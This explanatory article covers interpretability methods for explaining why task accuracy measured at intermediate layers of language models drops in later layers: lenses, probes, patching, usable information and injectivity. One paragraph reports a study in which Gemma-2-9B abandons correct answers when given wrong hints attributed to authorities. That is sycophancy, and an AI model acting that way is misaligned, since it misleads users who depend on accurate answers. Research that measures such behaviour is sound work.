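# Why task accuracy falls in the later layers of large language models, and whether copied task information is lost

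## How accuracy is measured layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes each prediction in a fixed sequence of steps, called layers. Researchers can take the intermediate result after any layer and test how good an answer it already supports. Repeating the test at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. In many of these curves, accuracy is highest around the middle of the network and lower towards the end, even though the model's actual answer comes from the end. The fall may sometimes mean that the later layers have lost information that earlier layers copied from the prompt, but its meaning depends on which of three quite different methods researchers used to draw the curve.

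### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 model on which much of the early work rests, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers. Every token position keeps its own vector all the way up. A layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest standing:

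h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state, the vector at one position after l layers, and f is what the next layer computes. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, f consists of an attention step, which also takes in the states at earlier positions, and then an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that a hidden state is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. They point out that information, once added, stays in its part of the stream unless a later layer deletes it by writing its negative. They had seen only hints of components that do this. Because information persists by default, inferring a loss from a falling accuracy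 curve requires some evidence that a later layer deleted it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Attention lets the vector at each position depend on earlier tokens. With MLPs alone, it could depend only on the token at that position. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head derives a query, a key and a value from every hidden state. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. It then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result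 to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information between tokens, but "copying" is more exact because the source position keeps what it had. The copy is seldom verbatim, because the head's matrices pick out some directions of the source state and re-encode them at the destination. Information is copied only from earlier tokens to later ones.

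### One prompt, and what attention might copy in it

In-context learning is performing a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Each worked example, an input with its label, is a demonstration. The prompt below has two of them and then a query. It follows the template that Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, used for sentiment:

> Review: Dull and far too long. Sentiment: Negative
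> Review: Funny and warm throughout. Sentiment: Positive
> Review: I left before the end. Sentiment:

The correct next token is "Negative". The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position, which is the colon after the third "Sentiment". At the bottom of the network, that state encodes little more than the colon, so attention has to bring in the information needed to choose between the two labels.

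The model could choose the label as follows. Attention heads at the token "Negative" copy the class of the preceding review, unfavourable, into that token's residual stream, which then holds both the label and its class. Heads at "Positive" do the same for the second review. Meanwhile, the last colon receives the class of the third review. In later layers, other heads at the colon compare this class with the classes stored at the two label tokens and copy the matching label.

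Experiments support something close to this. Wang and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. When they stopped the label words from attending to the preceding text in the first five layers, the models' answers changed a great deal. Doing the same in the last five layers made almost no difference. In the deep layers, the attention from the final position to each label word predicted the answer fairly well, with a score near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give a more detailed account of three newer models with three to four billion parameters. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write a sentence's class into its label token, and about ninety heads in the upper layers match the query against those classes and copy out the label.

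Gao and Gao mostly used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". This matters because a model can get some answers right from the meanings of "Positive" and "Negative" alone, so its accuracy on the prompt above could stay high even if no information from the demonstrations reached the last colon.

The example also shows why "the state at layer 20" is an incomplete description. This prompt has about thirty tokens, and each has its own hidden state after every layer. The class of the first review may be easy to find in one token's state and absent from the next token's.

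### Three curves with one name

The most direct way to plot accuracy by layer is to decode a prediction at each layer. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a method for this, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer and takes the highest-ranked token as the prediction. (The tuned lens, a later variant, first passes the state through a learned correction for that layer.) Accuracy at layer l is the share of prompts on which the top token is the right one. A fall between layers 20 and 21 means only that the output matrix ranks the right token first on fewer prompts at layer 21 than at layer 20. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's normal output, so the curve always ends at the model's real accuracy.

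A layer-by-layer accuracy curve can show that a middle layer supported a better answer than the final one only if it scores each layer against the correct answer. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take speech as input, instead counts a layer as right if its top three tokens include the one that the model ranks first at the last layer. A curve scored this way always reaches 100% at the last layer, even when the model's final answers are wrong.

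The second kind of curve shows the accuracy of trained probes. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether a property can be read from them, such as whether the third review is favourable. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the state by a learned matrix, adds a constant and picks the class with the highest score. Each layer gets its own probe, so a fall from layer 20 to layer 21 means that the probe trained at layer 21 classifies fewer unseen examples correctly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that high accuracy shows the property is decodable but leaves open whether the model uses it. Low accuracy suggests either that the property is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it.

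The output matrix used by the lens is itself a linear classifier, so a trained linear probe should be able to separate right answers from wrong ones wherever the lens can. A probe can also succeed where the lens fails, because a state can encode the answer along directions that the output matrix does not pick up, as *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) and *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) both note. Lens and probe accuracy can therefore differ at any depth, and *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025), which followed several models through training, recorded them separately for each layer. Probe accuracy at the final layer also need not equal the model's own accuracy. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) used a simple classifier that assigns a state to the class whose average state is nearest.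 It scored 84.27% on states from layer 34 and 83.24% after the full network, a decline of about one percentage point.

The third curve comes from activation patching, which intervenes in the model's computation. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes, researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect and save the internal states from a run on the first. They then run the second prompt, replace one of its states with the corresponding saved state, and measure how much the output changes. Patching a state from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching in the other direction tests whether the model needs the original state to keep the answer. The two directions can give different results, since a state may be necessary without being sufficient.

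If a patching curve falls between layers 20 and 21, replacing the state at that position has less effect at layer 21 than at layer 20. Part of the curve's shape follows from the architecture alone, whatever information the states contain. Suppose the two runs differ only in the first review. Replacing the whole hidden state at the first label token after the last layer cannot affect the answer, because no attention step remains to carry anything from there to the final colon. The curve for that token must therefore end at zero. The curve for the final colon must end at the full effect, because the output depends only on the colon's state after the last layer.

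Gao and Gao's results for Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, fit the first case. They changed the class of the sentence in one demonstration, which shifted the model's preference for the right label by 0.23 on a logarithmic scale. Patching what attention takes from the label tokens reproduced 0.02 of this shift in layers 0–6, 0.15 in layers 7–13, 0.15 in layers 14–20 and 0.04 in layers 21–27. These patches were separate, so their effects need not add up to the total. They infer that the class is not yet stored at the label tokens in the early layers, and that attention has already copied it from them by the late layers. A probe might still find the class at the label token in layer 25.

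Some experiments insert a state, called a task vector, into a prompt that has no demonstrations, to test whether it makes the model perform the task. The curve then shows the accuracy for each layer at which the vector is inserted.

Ablation is a coarser intervention that shows what depends on a component by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average over many prompts. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If removing some heads lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, the score is 0.33. The formula doesn't account for chance. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so heads whose removal takes the model from 90% to guessing would score only 0.44.

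### Peaks, dips and plateaus

"Mid-layer drop" can mean either that accuracy peaks in the middle of the network and then declines to the end, or that it dips in the middle and then recovers.

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) found a late decline when it used probes to identify where the relevant document was in a long input. Probe accuracy fell after its peak when the document was in the middle of the input, and was highest when the document was at the start or the end. How accuracy changes across layers can therefore depend on where the information is in the prompt, and it can also depend on the model. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), the accuracy of probes for the type of task peaked around layers 5–6 in distilgpt2 and then levelled off or declined, while in gpt2-medium it kept improving to nearly 90% in the final layers. The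 distilgpt2 result is weak evidence of a late decline, since that model has only six layers.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a dip with recovery in tests of hidden states on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity. Scores rose from the early to the middle layers, then fell before recovering near the top. Such a recovery counts against permanent loss, because the model evidently still held the information needed for the test somewhere. It does not prove that the information stayed at the tested position, since later attention heads may have copied it there again from another token.

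Accuracy sometimes plateaus. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of probes for emotional factors settled near 100% in the middle layers and stayed there. Accuracy this close to its ceiling can't show whether the encoding grows stronger or weaker. Probes trained on very early layers did poorly on later ones, so applying one early probe to every layer would have shown a fall that did not appear with probes trained separately on each layer. *AdaptiveK* (2025) is a borderline case. Its probe for text complexity reached a correlation of 0.814 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, and 0.801 at layer 24. The study mentions both a plateau and a late decline, and either description is reasonable.

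Accuracy does not always fall in the later layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the logit lens to 204,800 tokens in a twelve-layer model, and the share of correct top predictions rose from 0.7% before the first layer to 39.0% after the last.

### Accuracy, probability and margin

The shape of a curve can also depend on which metric is plotted. For the review prompt, the margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, which equals the difference between their logits. Gao and Gao score their prompts this way, in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the other. If the two labels are the only candidates, accuracy depends only on whether the margin is above zero.

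If the margin shrinks from 3.0 to 0.2 over a few layers, the probability of the right label relative to the wrong one falls from 95% to 55%, but accuracy does not change. A further drop from 0.2 to −0.2 lowers the probability only to 45% but makes the answer wrong. A late fall in accuracy may therefore come from small shifts on prompts whose margins were always close to zero, while much larger changes on other prompts do not affect it.

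The margin between two labels doesn't show how either ranks in the whole vocabulary. If the correct label, "Negative", has a probability of 2% and "Positive" has 1%, the margin is about 0.7 nats in favor of "Negative". But if any other token has a probability above 2%, the layer is wrong when accuracy is measured by the single top token.

Heimersheim and Nanda show these measures diverging in a patching experiment with GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15. Its probability rises sharply around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and soon saturates. They trust the logit difference most, but caution that a patch that merely damages the model can bring the two answers' logits closer together, which looks like partial success.

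The choice of metric can change the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. Their ratio measuring how strongly the effect concentrates on the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the share of predictions that a patch flips and the drop in logit difference, and treats the drop in logit difference as the better guide to whether the patch worked.

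## Five explanations for a late drop, with a worked example

Late drops also appear in recent measurements. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) built classifiers on the hidden states of 16 language models. For most models, classifier performance peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers and then declined. In *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2* (2026), zero-shot accuracy at the final layer was more than ten percentage points below its peak in seven of ten conditions. In one condition, however, Gemma-2 ended at its peak of 93.33%. At least five causes could produce such a drop, and only one of them is a loss of information.

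### The five explanations

One explanation is representation drift, in which later layers re-encode the information along directions that the lens or probe does not read. The mismatch can be large in the middle of the network. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned linear lens decoded the middle layers four to seven times as accurately as the raw one. But the logit lens should fit better towards the end, because it uses the final layer's own readout. Drift therefore explains a late fall in a lens curve only if the signal first aligned with the output matrix and then lost that alignment. It is a more natural explanation when researchers apply a probe trained on an early layer to later ones.

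Erasure means later layers delete the information from the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found attention heads in a four-layer model that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. This removal misleads anyone who multiplies an early head's output by the output matrix to estimate its contribution to the answer, because the estimate includes an effect that a later head cancels.

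Information erased at one layer can return at a later one. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) removed a numerical property of the input from the hidden states of a model trained on astronomical data. A linear probe explained 90% of the property's variance before the removal and essentially none afterward, even when the probe was retrained. One attention step later, the property was nearly as decodable as it was without the removal. The study could not determine whether the model had recomputed the old representation or formed a different one.

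Information can also survive but be outweighed by a competing signal. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, give an example in which the prompt supports the answer "Google" but the model answers "Apple". "Google" ranks first at layer 26 but not at the final layer. They also tested Llama2-7B on CounterFact, a set of questions whose prompts often contradict what the model learned in training. Taking the answer from the best earlier layer raised accuracy from 54.32% to 70.76%. Accuracy rose from 42.53% to 66.47% on questions where the prompt did not match the model's prior knowledge, and fell from 90.90% to 86.86% on the others. A general loss of information in the late layers should have hurt both groups. The split fits an override better, in which late layers add the remembered answer to a state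 that already supported the prompt's answer.

An override is easy to mistake for erasure. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B wrong hints, attributed to sources such as a board-certified physician, and probed for the correct answer. On questions where the hint changed the model's answer, probe accuracy fell below chance, and the paper concludes that the model had actively erased the correct answer. However, a probe with no information should score about chance. A score reliably below chance suggests that the state still contains something related to the answer, perhaps the hinted option in the directions that the probe uses to identify the correct one.

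The fourth explanation is that the model has already used the information. It may have turned the class of a review into the label "Negative", so the class itself no longer has to be readable. Or attention may have copied the class to another token. *InfoFlow* (2026) describes this kind of movement with a simplified model that replaces each hidden state with the set of input positions whose information is still accessible there. At the start, each set contains only its own position. At every layer, a position's new set can draw only on its previous set and the sets of the positions its attention heads select. The output depends on one position's set after the last layer, so the other sets can shrink in late layers without affecting the output.

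*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* also found that the model answered correctly more often when probe accuracy for the relevant document's position peaked in an earlier layer. This fits this explanation. If the decline after the peak were a harmful loss, an earlier peak would leave more layers in which to lose the information, and so should go with worse answers. But the result is only a correlation, and it does not show that the model had used the position by the time probe accuracy declined.

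The fifth explanation applies only to experiments that insert a state into a run. Suppose researchers insert a task vector at the prompt's final colon after layer 26 of a 28-layer model. The model then has two layers left to apply the task to the query and produce the label. If this normally takes ten layers, accuracy will be low however good the vector is. A late drop in accuracy in such an experiment reflects how much computation remains and doesn't show that the model's own state at layer 26 has lost the task.

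### What each explanation predicts

Suppose accuracy falls after layer 20. For each explanation, the table gives the results to expect in the layers after that if it alone holds. The source is the token that attention copies from, such as the first label in the review prompt, and the destination is the final colon. The patched-in states come from a run in which the relevant class is reversed. The entries follow from how the methods work, and several explanations may hold at once in a real network.

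| Explanation | Fixed lens | Retrained probe | Patching at the source | Patching at the destination | Ablating the late components responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Falls | Stays high | Little effect once copying is over | Changes the answer if later layers can read the new encoding | Lens recovers; the final answer may get worse |
| Erasure | Falls to chance | Falls to chance | Little effect | Little effect after the erasure | Lens and probe recover |
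| Override | Falls, sometimes below chance | Stays high | Little effect once copying is over | Shifts the margin; the answer may not flip | Lens and final answer recover |
| Use | Falls for the used information, rises for the answer | May fall for the used information; high for the answer at the destination | Effect fades | Effect grows | Final answer gets worse |
| Late insertion | No fall in an ordinary run | No fall in an ordinary run | Effect reaches zero by the last layer | A task vector stops working; a complete state from a matching run still works | Earlier insertions may fail too |

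A retrained probe can distinguish drift from erasure, which the lens alone cannot do. The probe can't distinguish drift from an override, because the information stays readable in both cases, but ablation helps. Removing an overriding component should improve the model's answer, while removing one that re-encodes information for later layers should make it worse. An improvement is stronger evidence than a decline, because removing almost any component can damage a model.

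A probe at a single token cannot show whether information was erased or moved to another token, so researchers also have to test other positions. Patching at the source token cannot show this either, because its effect fades in both cases.

### A vector with three numbers

Some of these differences are easy to calculate with a hidden state of only three numbers. The first number is +2 if the review is unfavourable and −2 if it is favourable, and the other two are the same for both classes. The lens divides the first number by the length of the vector, as a stand-in for the model's final normalisation, and predicts "Negative" if the result is above zero. For an unfavourable review, the state starts as (2, 1, 0). Its length is √5, or about 2.24, so the lens value is 2/2.24 = 0.89.

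| Change in a later layer | Unfavourable review | Lens | Favourable review | Lens | Retrained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 0.89 | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.89 | Succeeds |
| Signal moves to the third number | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | (0, 1, −2) | 0 | Succeeds |
| Signal disappears | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | Fails |
| Layer subtracts 3 from the first number | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.71 | (−5, 1, 0) | −0.98 | Succeeds |
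| Layer adds 8 to the second number | (2, 9, 0) | 0.22 | (−2, 9, 0) | −0.22 | Succeeds |

The lens gives zero for both classes whether the signal moves or disappears. Only the probe distinguishes the two cases, because retraining lets it use the third number instead of the first. If attention had copied the class to another token before a layer deleted it here, the state would also be (0, 1, 0), and the probe at this token would fail as it does when the signal disappears.

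Subtracting 3 represents an override, in which a later layer pushes every state towards "Positive". The lens now gets every unfavourable review wrong, so if the classes are equally common, its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The two classes are still as far apart as before, and a probe with its threshold moved from 0 to −3 separates them perfectly. Patching would replace −1 with −5, which changes the score but leaves the answer at "Positive", so a study that counts only flipped answers would miss the effect.

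Adding 8 to the second number makes the vector longer without changing the class signal. The lens value falls from 0.89 to 0.22 but keeps its sign, so confidence drops and accuracy doesn't change. With a real vocabulary, an unrelated token could then rank first, which would lower top-token accuracy even though the class signal had not weakened.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the same comparison of lens and probe on a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. It measures both by AUC, the chance that a random example of one class gets a higher score than a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Applied to the fourth layer, the model's final classifier scored 0.111, while a retrained probe scored 0.977. The probe already scored 0.971 at the first layer, so the information was there throughout.

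An AUC of 0.111 means the final classifier mostly ranked the classes in reverse. A constant shift would not do this, because it keeps the scores in the same order. In the example, subtracting 3 from each score leaves −0.71 above −0.98, so AUC stays at 1 while accuracy falls to 50%. Plotting both measures can therefore help tell a shift from a change of direction.

### Usable information

The states (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0) contain the same amount of information about the class under the usual measure, Shannon's mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally common classes, the uncertainty is one bit, and either state removes all of it. The measure assumes unlimited computation, so an encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational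 Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate an alternative measure.

They first fix a family V of allowed readers, for instance all linear classifiers. Each reader assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, here the class, either from the state X or without seeing it. Usable information, or V-information, is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p that any reader in the family can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the true class. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when readers are not given the state. Readers may ignore the state, so the difference H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X) is never negative.

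In the three-number example, a linear reader can extract one bit both before and after the signal moves to the third number, but the original lens can extract nothing after the move. Once the state is (0, 1, 0) for both classes, no reader, however powerful, can extract any information about the class.

Usable information can also increase with depth. Applying a function to the state cannot increase its Shannon information about the class, but Xu and colleagues show that it can increase usable information, as when decryption makes a text readable. Conversely, a layer can make information less usable without destroying any of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly non-linear encoding may have high total information but little that a simple reader can use.

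What a falling curve means depends on the choice of family. Yuan and colleagues plot V-information by layer and find that in Llama models it is generally higher in intermediate layers than at the end. They use only the logit lens to read the states, so their curves show that the output matrix can extract less of the answer from the late states. Drift, erasure or an override could each cause this.

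*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a trained probe also estimates usable information, meaning what probes of its family can use. The paper examines an apparent late loss in RoBERTa, an older twelve-layer model, where probes for a word's part of speech did worse in the later layers. Part of speech is largely predictable from the word alone. To isolate what context contributes, the researchers trained one probe on the input embedding, the vector for the word before any layer has processed it, and another on the embedding together with a later hidden state. The difference between the two probes' results measures what the later state adds. This added information lasted into much deeper layers, and the decline came from information already available in the input embedding. For named entities and sentiment, accounting for the embedding did not change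 the pattern across layers.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommend using the most powerful probe available to estimate mutual information, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong target. Causal tests have a similar problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study tests that match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, so such a test is informative only if the function is limited in some way.

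The model's own answer depends on what the remaining layers and the output matrix can extract. A linear probe may miss information that they can extract.

### Injective language models

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that standard language models almost surely give different prompts different hidden states at the last token. That final state therefore determines the whole prompt, including every label and the text of every review. They conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

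The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

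For any two prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights fall in with probability zero. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts, for example by making one attention head copy the first token on which they differ. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that gradient steps do not move the random weights into the set where the distance is zero.

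They also compared the final-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states grew from 0.001 at the first layer to 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. This growth may come from longer vectors rather than from late layers separating prompts better. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) attributes similar growth in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models to vector length, and found that the separation stayed roughly constant after he rescaled each layer.

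Von Strauss also stresses that the mathematics assumes idealised real numbers. When he rounded hidden states to 4 bits, a modest number of prompts ended up with identical states, mostly in deeper layers. He found none at 8 bits. The result also doesn't extend to every vector a researcher might insert. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a transformer's components can map different arbitrary vectors to the same output, and that language models are invertible only over actual token inputs. A task vector made by averaging several states may not correspond to any text.

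Taken literally, injectivity rules out complete erasure at the last token, since different prompts could not all end in (0, 1, 0). But the class can still become nearly unreadable in practice. Suppose the first number is now only +0.001 or −0.001, depending on the class, and other details of the prompt add a value spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Every prompt can still have its own state, but checking whether the first number is above zero classifies only 50.1% of reviews correctly. A reader with the exact contribution of each detail could subtract it and recover the class. Hewitt and colleagues give a more extreme case, a function that assigns each sentence its own whole number. The number identifies the sentence, so it has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's representation does, but it is far less useful.

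Nikolaou and colleagues recover text in practice. Their algorithm works through the positions in order. At each one, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the recorded state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds on average. But it identifies each token from the state at that token's own position, so it needs the states at all positions. Its success therefore doesn't show that the state at the final colon contains the first review's class in an accessible form. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work. The algorithm can also extract far more from a state than any part of the model can, because no later layer can rerun the network on thousands of candidate tokens.

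Pimentel and colleagues had reached a similar point in 2020. If every hidden state is unique, as they assumed, then BERT, an older model that takes in text from both directions, has exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They concluded that research should turn to how easily a reader can extract the information. In theory, BERT's states are at least as informative about parts of speech as a fixed vector for each word. But in their experiments, the trained probes extracted less information from BERT than from the fixed vectors in six of eleven languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attributed to limited training data.

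Even a difference that a probe can read may have no effect on the answer. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) separates the directions in which prompts differ from those to which the output is sensitive. For a small change δ in the hidden state, the next-token distribution changes by about ½δᵀFδ, where the matrix F measures the output's sensitivity in each direction. If two states differ only in directions where F is close to zero, a probe can identify their prompts perfectly even though they lead to almost the same prediction. This approximation holds only for small changes. When Bell deleted the 128 most sensitive directions, as estimated from 200 samples, at a middle layer of Mistral-7B, the next-token distribution changed by only 0.06 nats. Local sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to which information the later layers use, and patching or ablation is needed to identify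 it.

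## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens needs no training and only one run of the model. nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* and found that GPT-2's predictions moved gradually towards the final output from layer to layer, often coming close to it long before the last layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then improved. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model first predicted "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". If later layers normally refine guesses like this, a middle layer that is more accurate than the last one needs an explanation.

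The post measured convergence against the model's final output, though, not against the next word in the text. It tracked the rank of the model's final top token and the KL divergence, a measure of how far each layer's probability distribution differed from the final one. As with the speech models described earlier, such a curve can't show a late drop in accuracy. After "model with 175", for example, GPT-2 moved from "million" to a comma, which counts as progress by this measure even though the real text continued with "billion".

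In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 has to copy a word. The text says that people sometimes use "plasma" to mean a state of matter, then continues with "Other times, when people say plasma". GPT-2 predicts the second "plasma" correctly, but the word becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually prominent through the network. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later layers can copy them. If so, the model had the word all along, but a lens at the last position did not show it in most layers.

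### What the formula leaves out

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output as a function of the hidden state after any layer l:

output = Norm[h(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(L)] · W

Here u(k) is what layer k adds to the residual stream, L is the last layer, Norm is the final normalisation and W is the output matrix. The logit lens drops all the remaining updates:

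logit lens at layer l = Norm[h(l)] · W

The two formulas agree exactly after the last layer because no updates remain to be dropped. At an earlier layer, using the lens is equivalent to setting the output of every later layer to zero at that position, as Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

A lens curve therefore shows how accurate the model would be if it were cut off after each layer. If accuracy falls from 70% at layer 20 to 60% at the end, skipping the later layers would have produced better answers on those prompts, whatever the hidden states encode. The fall does not imply that the final state contains less information, nor does low accuracy at layer 10 imply that the state there contains little.

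A shortened model may not work at all. Nostalgebraist imagines a network that does the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector. Rotation loses no information, but the output matrix could not decode the rotated states. This problem is less likely in ordinary transformers because each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy to keep the existing encoding, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

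The lens failed on several models released after GPT-2. In Belrose and colleagues' example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Nostalgebraist had tried to make it work for the GPT-Neo family in 2021 by keeping the last layer's update in the formula, but this only partly helped. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. If this happened on the review prompt, the lens would predict a colon at the final colon, which is no evidence about the label.

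Part of the trouble is that zero isn't a neutral value. Replacing a component's output deletes information, but Li and Janson point out that it may also feed the later computation a value that never occurred in training. To estimate how much damage this second effect causes, they trained the replacement constant to do as little harm as possible. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, this optimal constant caused only 11.1% of the damage that zero caused for the median component, so most of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of value rather than the deleted information. That result concerns single attention heads and MLPs, whereas the logit lens zeroes everything above layer l at once.

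The lens is also biased towards some words. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over many positions, both with the lens and at the final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion, differed by 0.0068 bits.

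On a two-label task, a lens that is biased towards "Positive" distorts accuracy, just as subtracting 3 did in the three-number example. Calibrated accuracy reduces this problem by shifting the threshold between the labels, for instance to the median score. Belrose and colleagues use it for classification, as do Li and Janson.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct the lens in two steps. Later layers may add something far from zero on average, and the model may depend on that average. They therefore add a learned vector b(l) to the hidden state before decoding it. To deal with representation drift, they also multiply the state by a learned matrix A(l), which translates the encoding of layer l into the one that the output matrix expects:

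tuned lens at layer l = Norm[A(l) h(l) + b(l)] · W

The tuned lens gives each layer its own affine map, which is a linear transformation plus a constant, and leaves the model's weights frozen. Before training, A(l) leaves the state unchanged, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Training on ordinary text then adjusts A(l) and b(l) to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution at each position.

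Training the lens does not use the correct answers. A lens trained on them could learn things that the model itself had not, which is a standard worry about probes.

If the class signal in that example has moved to the third number, a suitable A(l) moves it back. It turns (0, 1, 2) into (2, 1, 0), and the lens again gives 0.89. But training will produce this matrix only if the signal also influences the final output.

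Belrose and colleagues examined how much the encoding changes by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how the numbers in a hidden state vary together. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions with enough variance to dominate the comparison. Without these two, the covariance drifts smoothly with depth. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer. A translator (their name for the pair of A and b) trained on one layer usually performs only modestly worse on neighbouring layers, and the gap grows as the covariances become less alike.

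The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. It also seems to depend on much the same features as the model. When the researchers erased directions from the states at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the tuned lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

The correction does not always help. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the tuned lens to language models that take images as input, at the positions that hold image content. The tuned lens did better than the logit lens for one of four models, by 1.8 percentage points, and worse for the other three. This is probably because a model seldom has to predict a word at these positions, so its final output there is a poor training target for the lens.

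### Both lenses on the same tokens

*Darkness Visible* reports results from both lenses for every layer of GPT-2 Small. The table shows the percentage of tokens for which the correct next token ranked first, for selected layers. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| State after | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.7 | 3.5 | +2.8 |
| Layer 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | +6.0 |
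| Layer 4 | 5.9 | 12.6 | +6.7 |
| Layer 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 | +8.2 |
| Layer 7 | 17.0 | 24.6 | +7.6 |
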